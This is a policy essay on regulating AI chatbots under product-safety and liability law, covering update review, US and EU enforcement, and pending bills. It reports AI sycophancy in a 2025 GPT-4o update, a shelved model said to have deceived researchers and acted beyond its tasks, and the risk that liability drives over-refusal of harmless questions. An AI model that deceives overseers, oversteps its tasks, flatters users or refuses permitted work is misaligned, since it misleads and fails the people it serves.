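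Requiring providers to analyse every change first would have made the April 2025 episode worse, because OpenAI's quickest remedy, rewriting the hidden instructions on a Sunday night, was itself a change. Any strict rule needs an exception for emergency fixes and for restoring a version that the provider has already analysed.

Reviewing safety only when a new model is released is much cheaper, but it would have missed the problem entirely. OpenAI had released five major updates under the name GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training. A rule based on names would also give providers a reason to keep the same name.

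A measured shift in behaviour is the best of the three in principle, because it is closest to what hurts people, but detecting a shift takes more tests when the behaviour is rare. If flattering replies rise from 20% of test conversations to 25%, the provider needs about 1,100 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If harmful replies double from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the provider needs about 23,500 conversations with each version, more than 20 times as many, for the same chance of detecting the change.

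Checking many behaviours also produces false alarms. If a provider checks 40 independent behaviours at that threshold, an update that changes none of them will still set off at least one alarm 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The provider would have to repeat the failed tests or use a stricter threshold, and either would require still more conversations.

Gradual drift is easier to deal with. The provider should compare each new version with the last one it fully analysed. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten updates that each made the assistant four points more sycophantic would all pass a five-point limit, even though together they would add 40 points.

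Combining triggers would work better than relying on any one. Every version, including one that changes only the hidden instructions, would go through a short standard test, and the provider would repeat the full analysis if the test showed a shift. The provider would also repeat the analysis, regardless of the test result, after adding a feature such as memory, opening the assistant to a new age group, or changing what it rewards the model for in training. This last trigger would have required a full analysis of the April update even without a test for sycophancy, because OpenAI knew before testing that it was adding the thumbs-up signal.

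Although OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals, this rule would not apply constantly, because most experiments never reach the public. Five full analyses a year is a modest burden for a product with hundreds of millions of users, as long as the provider analyses each update as a whole, not each component separately.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised during internal testing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI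 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to treat deception and other bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It came at some commercial cost, because the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. If a rule had required a new analysis only for new models, 6.1 might have been treated as a minor update because of its version number, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month.

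This is weaker evidence that such checks protect people like the distressed teenager in the hazard analysis. The reported failures concerned deception and unauthorised actions, which testers can often recognise in a single task, while sycophancy may cause harm over weeks of pleasant conversation. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

Product safety law barely covers versions that never go on sale. The EU regulation requires a risk analysis only for products that a manufacturer places on the market, so authorities have no file on GPT-6.1 Astra to request. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because the same fault may later cause a crash. A similar reporting duty for AI assistants would let an authority check whether a provider had fixed a reported fault in its next release.

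## Who would enforce these duties

Near-miss reports and hazard analyses are useful only if an authority can read them, test the product and act. As of December 2026, no authority in the EU or the United States appears to have used general product safety law against a chatbot. Regulators that have acted against chatbots have used other laws. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked the companion app Replika in 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks.

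### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The CPSC is the obvious American candidate because it can order recalls, provided that an assistant counts as an "article". But it is small and getting smaller. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2025) put its staff at 534 full-time employees in 2025, and USAFacts counted 421 in May 2026. That is fewer than the 459 positions in the agency's own request for fiscal 2027, which would cut its funding to $135 million, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). Congress last gave it a regular appropriation for 2024, of about $151 million, Mondaq reports. (The $212.6 million that Baiocco and Stone gave for that year appears to be what the agency had asked for.)

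The agency has also had a long legal fight over its leadership. In May 2025 its three Democratic commissioners voted to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, from entering its headquarters to fire staff. President Trump dismissed the three later that day. A judge briefly reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026 and the judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). By then, two new commissioners had restored the agency's quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

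The CPSC can vote again, but the president can remove any commissioner whose vote he dislikes. This matters more for an AI assistant than for a heater, because an agency that can recall an assistant for what it writes has some power over speech. A president could use that power against a company whose assistant criticised him.

The administration also wants to move the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would take an act of Congress. The National Consumers League (2026) and 138 other groups and individuals oppose any drastic restructuring. The move might help a little with chatbots, since the department has psychiatric expertise that the CPSC lacks, but the CPSC would no longer be a separate agency.

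The CPSC's recent choices suggest that it would not seek a test case for extending its 1972 statute to software. In August 2025 it withdrew four proposed rules, including one on table saws, even though these are clearly consumer products and it had expected the rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year. It said the proposals no longer matched its priorities and that it would write mandatory standards only where they were truly necessary.

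The agency also does not seem to be preparing for the technical work. Its staff published an AI strategy in August 2026, but it covers how the CPSC itself will use AI, for instance to sort injury data and screen imports, and includes no plan for supervising AI products that consumers use. The agency's data scientists could learn to test assistants, though finding out how a model behaves after fifty messages is quite different from classifying hospital records.

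Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff fear the CPSC is weaker than ever. The agency responds that its inspector general has credited the current leadership with fixing old management problems. Both could be right, since the CPSC could be better run and still too small for its job.

### European authorities

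In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce the general safety requirement. They can demand technical documents, buy products under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, they can require that access to a website be restricted. These powers suit an AI assistant quite well, because an inspector could open an account as a 15-year-old and see how the assistant responds.

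The authorities that would enforce these duties have mostly worked with physical goods. They sent 4,137 alerts through Safety Gate in 2024, more than a third of them about cosmetics. An inspector who knows how to have a face cream tested for a banned chemical would need outside help to test a chatbot for sycophancy.

The European Commission's AI Office has more of the right skills. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many work on policy and research funding. Under the AI Act it can demand information from a model's developer and evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code. Where one company makes both the model and the assistant, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the AI Office can also supervise the assistant, but only for compliance with the AI Act.

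National authorities therefore still enforce the general safety requirement, but the people best able to test an assistant work at the AI Office. A national authority could open the case and the AI Office could advise on the tests. Any country can act first, because product safety law does not reserve cases against a company for the country where it has its European headquarters.

### The FTC and the state attorneys general

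The Federal Trade Commission has over a thousand staff, including some technologists, but they also handle mergers, fraud and privacy. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test resembles the risk-utility test for defective design, and it can cover foreseeable misuse, since a distressed teenager cannot reasonably avoid harm from a chatbot's tendency she doesn't know about.

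The FTC can obtain orders that work much like a product withdrawal. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and it has no system for tracking injuries. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, which was about the FTC, also removed its commissioners' protection from dismissal.

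State attorneys general have been more active. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

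The allegations sound like a product safety case, but Florida has no product safety agency that could order a recall. Instead, its attorney general can use a consumer protection statute to seek court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each misled user as a violation, penalties for 100,000 users could reach $1 billion. The possible penalties Stan describes could therefore run into the billions, though a judge could count violations very differently.

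A serious weakness of enforcing safety this way is that a company accused of deceiving people about its product can comply by changing what it tells them. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers, a deception claim about future users would weaken, but teenagers would be no safer. Claims that the design is unfair avoid this problem but are harder to prove. The state also acts after the harm has occurred, without the hazard analysis or injury reports that a European authority could demand.

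A settlement could supply some of what is missing. The all-terrain vehicle makers accepted age limits in a court-approved agreement, and OpenAI could similarly agree to test each version, report injuries and let an outsider check. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to guide other plaintiffs and show lawmakers what they might prohibit, even if Florida loses. For the next few years, American enforcement will probably come mainly through suits like this one.

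### Proposals in Congress

The bill closest to product law is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and make a developer strictly liable for one that is defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue.

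Several of its definitions would settle much of what lawyers now argue about in court. A product's design would include its training data, its testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it had merely discovered sycophancy in its product rather than designed it. Harm would include emotional distress and financial loss, which goes further than the EU's Product Liability Directive. Terms of use could not waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit the company's liability.

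The bill does not provide for hazard analysis, injury reporting or recalls. A court could order a company to change or withdraw an assistant, but only after somebody sued. The court would have to consider whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", a phrase written for goods that leave the factory once. Judges would therefore have to decide whether each update to an assistant counts as a new distribution.

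On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more preventive approach, a duty of care that would require chatbot developers and deployers to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would have to test for those harms and publish the results, whereas the EU regulation lets a manufacturer keep its analysis on file until an authority asks for it. The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find the poor crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is plausible only if the law specified what to test. The Youth AI Safety Institute used its own 95% threshold, and a company left to choose might have picked 70%.

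The nearest thing to a recall power is in a draft bill that three senators were negotiating in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, so it would not cover a chatbot version that slowly leaves lonely users worse off. It would also override state AI laws, which could limit suits like Florida's, depending on the wording.

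| Proposal | What it borrows from product law | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product status, foreseeable misuse, strict liability | Hazard analysis, injury reports, recall | In a Senate committee, with no vote recorded |
| GUARD Act | An age limit on a type of product | Injury reports, recall | Approved by a Senate committee in April, with no floor vote reported |
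| Duty of care for minors | Foreseeable harm, testing before release | Adult users | An advocacy group's proposal |
| Senate draft on advanced models | Power to stop an unsafe product | Everyday injuries to users | In negotiation, with no text public in mid-September |
| CLAIM Act | Liability to people other than the user | Prevention before harm | A draft that a House Democrat released in October |

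No bill before Congress appears to give an agency the power to recall an assistant that people already use. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, has advanced furthest, and The Fulcrum reports that it was approved 22 to 0 in committee. PolicySoup's bill tracker lists no votes on the AI LEAD Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the CLAIM Act would help bystanders. Their claims fit poorly with a test based on what users expect.

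Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with this Congress. The AI LEAD Act would need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring.

### Model developer, app maker and app store

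Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a tutoring app for children on an American developer's model and distributes it through Apple's App Store. Under the EU product safety regulation, the Lyon company is the manufacturer because it markets the app under its own name. It must do the hazard analysis, report accidents and carry out any recall. The AI Act requires the model's developer to give the Lyon company documentation about the model's abilities and limits, but the developer does not become the app's manufacturer.

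Under the AI LEAD Act, most of the liability would fall on the American developer. A "deployer", such as the Lyon company, would be liable like a developer only if it intentionally misused the model or changed it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Removing the model's safeguards would probably meet that test, but writing hidden instructions for a friendly tutor would not. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place, which would matter to anyone building on a downloadable model from abroad.

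The European rule gives an injured child's family one company to complain to, the app maker, which knows who its users are. However, it may not be able to test the model properly, and the developer can replace the model without the app maker noticing. The American bill targets the developer, which knows the most about the model but may never have heard of the tutoring app. It would make sense for the app maker to carry the manufacturer's duties towards the public, and for the developer to be required to supply test results, warn of changes and fix dangers in the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have both sets of duties for their own assistants.

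An app store has a smaller role. If it counts as an online marketplace under the EU regulation, which is uncertain for free apps, it must act within two working days when an authority orders it to remove a dangerous product. In the US, the CPSC ruled in 2024 that Amazon was a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for other sellers, and so shared responsibility for recalling them. The comparison with Apple is reasonable because Apple stores and delivers apps, but Apple doesn't set the apps' hidden instructions or see the conversations. Removing an app from the store also doesn't delete it from phones that already have it, and a child can often reach the same assistant through a browser.

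### Cost, caution and small developers

Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, doubts that new liability laws are needed, because existing product liability law may already cover chatbots. It also expects new laws to help the largest companies. OpenAI can treat an occasional lawsuit as a nuisance, but a small team that gives its model away may have no insurance and no money for lawyers. Such teams might stop releasing models, leaving users with fewer choices. Public Knowledge would put responsibility on deployers that alter a model in harmful ways.

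A fixed compliance cost would burden small providers more than large ones. In an invented example, if a full hazard analysis cost $2 million, a provider with 500 million users would pay less than half a cent per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users would pay $100 per user. The start-up would probably close or sell itself to the larger company.

Critics also expect companies to make their products too cautious, since a developer would be liable for harmful answers but not for unhelpful refusals. Companies could also exclude children altogether, and California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 because it might have kept minors from using AI at all. Public Knowledge makes a similar objection to the GUARD Act, which it reads as covering nearly any chatbot, and adds that banning minors lets companies neglect safety for everyone else. It prefers a separate, more restricted version of the product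 for minors.

The AI LEAD Act's sponsors have a good answer to part of this. They say in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary that the bill does not prescribe particular steps, so a small developer could choose cheaper precautions. Public Knowledge also overstates the bill's reach. It says developers would have to prove that they had used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, but the bill makes the claimant prove that a better design existed, unless the developer's design is "manifestly unreasonable". It also warns of strict liability for unforeseeable uses, but the strict liability clause covers only foreseeable use and misuse, and exempts harm caused solely by a deployer's unauthorised changes. A small team would still have to pay a lawyer to establish this.

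The supporters' reply about existing law is also strong. Lawsuits over ChatGPT begin only after somebody has been hurt, and after more than a year they have not resolved whether it is a product. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

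One reason not to exempt small companies altogether is that a small company can have a dangerous product and millions of young users. Character.AI had about 20 million users before it went bankrupt. Duties could instead grow with the number of users and the likely severity of harm. A hobbyist's model would need only a short written analysis, while a companion app popular with teenagers would need a full one, even if few people worked on it. Public test sets would lower compliance costs for everyone, and regulators could reduce the incentive to refuse by measuring how often an assistant refuses harmless questions as well as how often it gives harmful answers.
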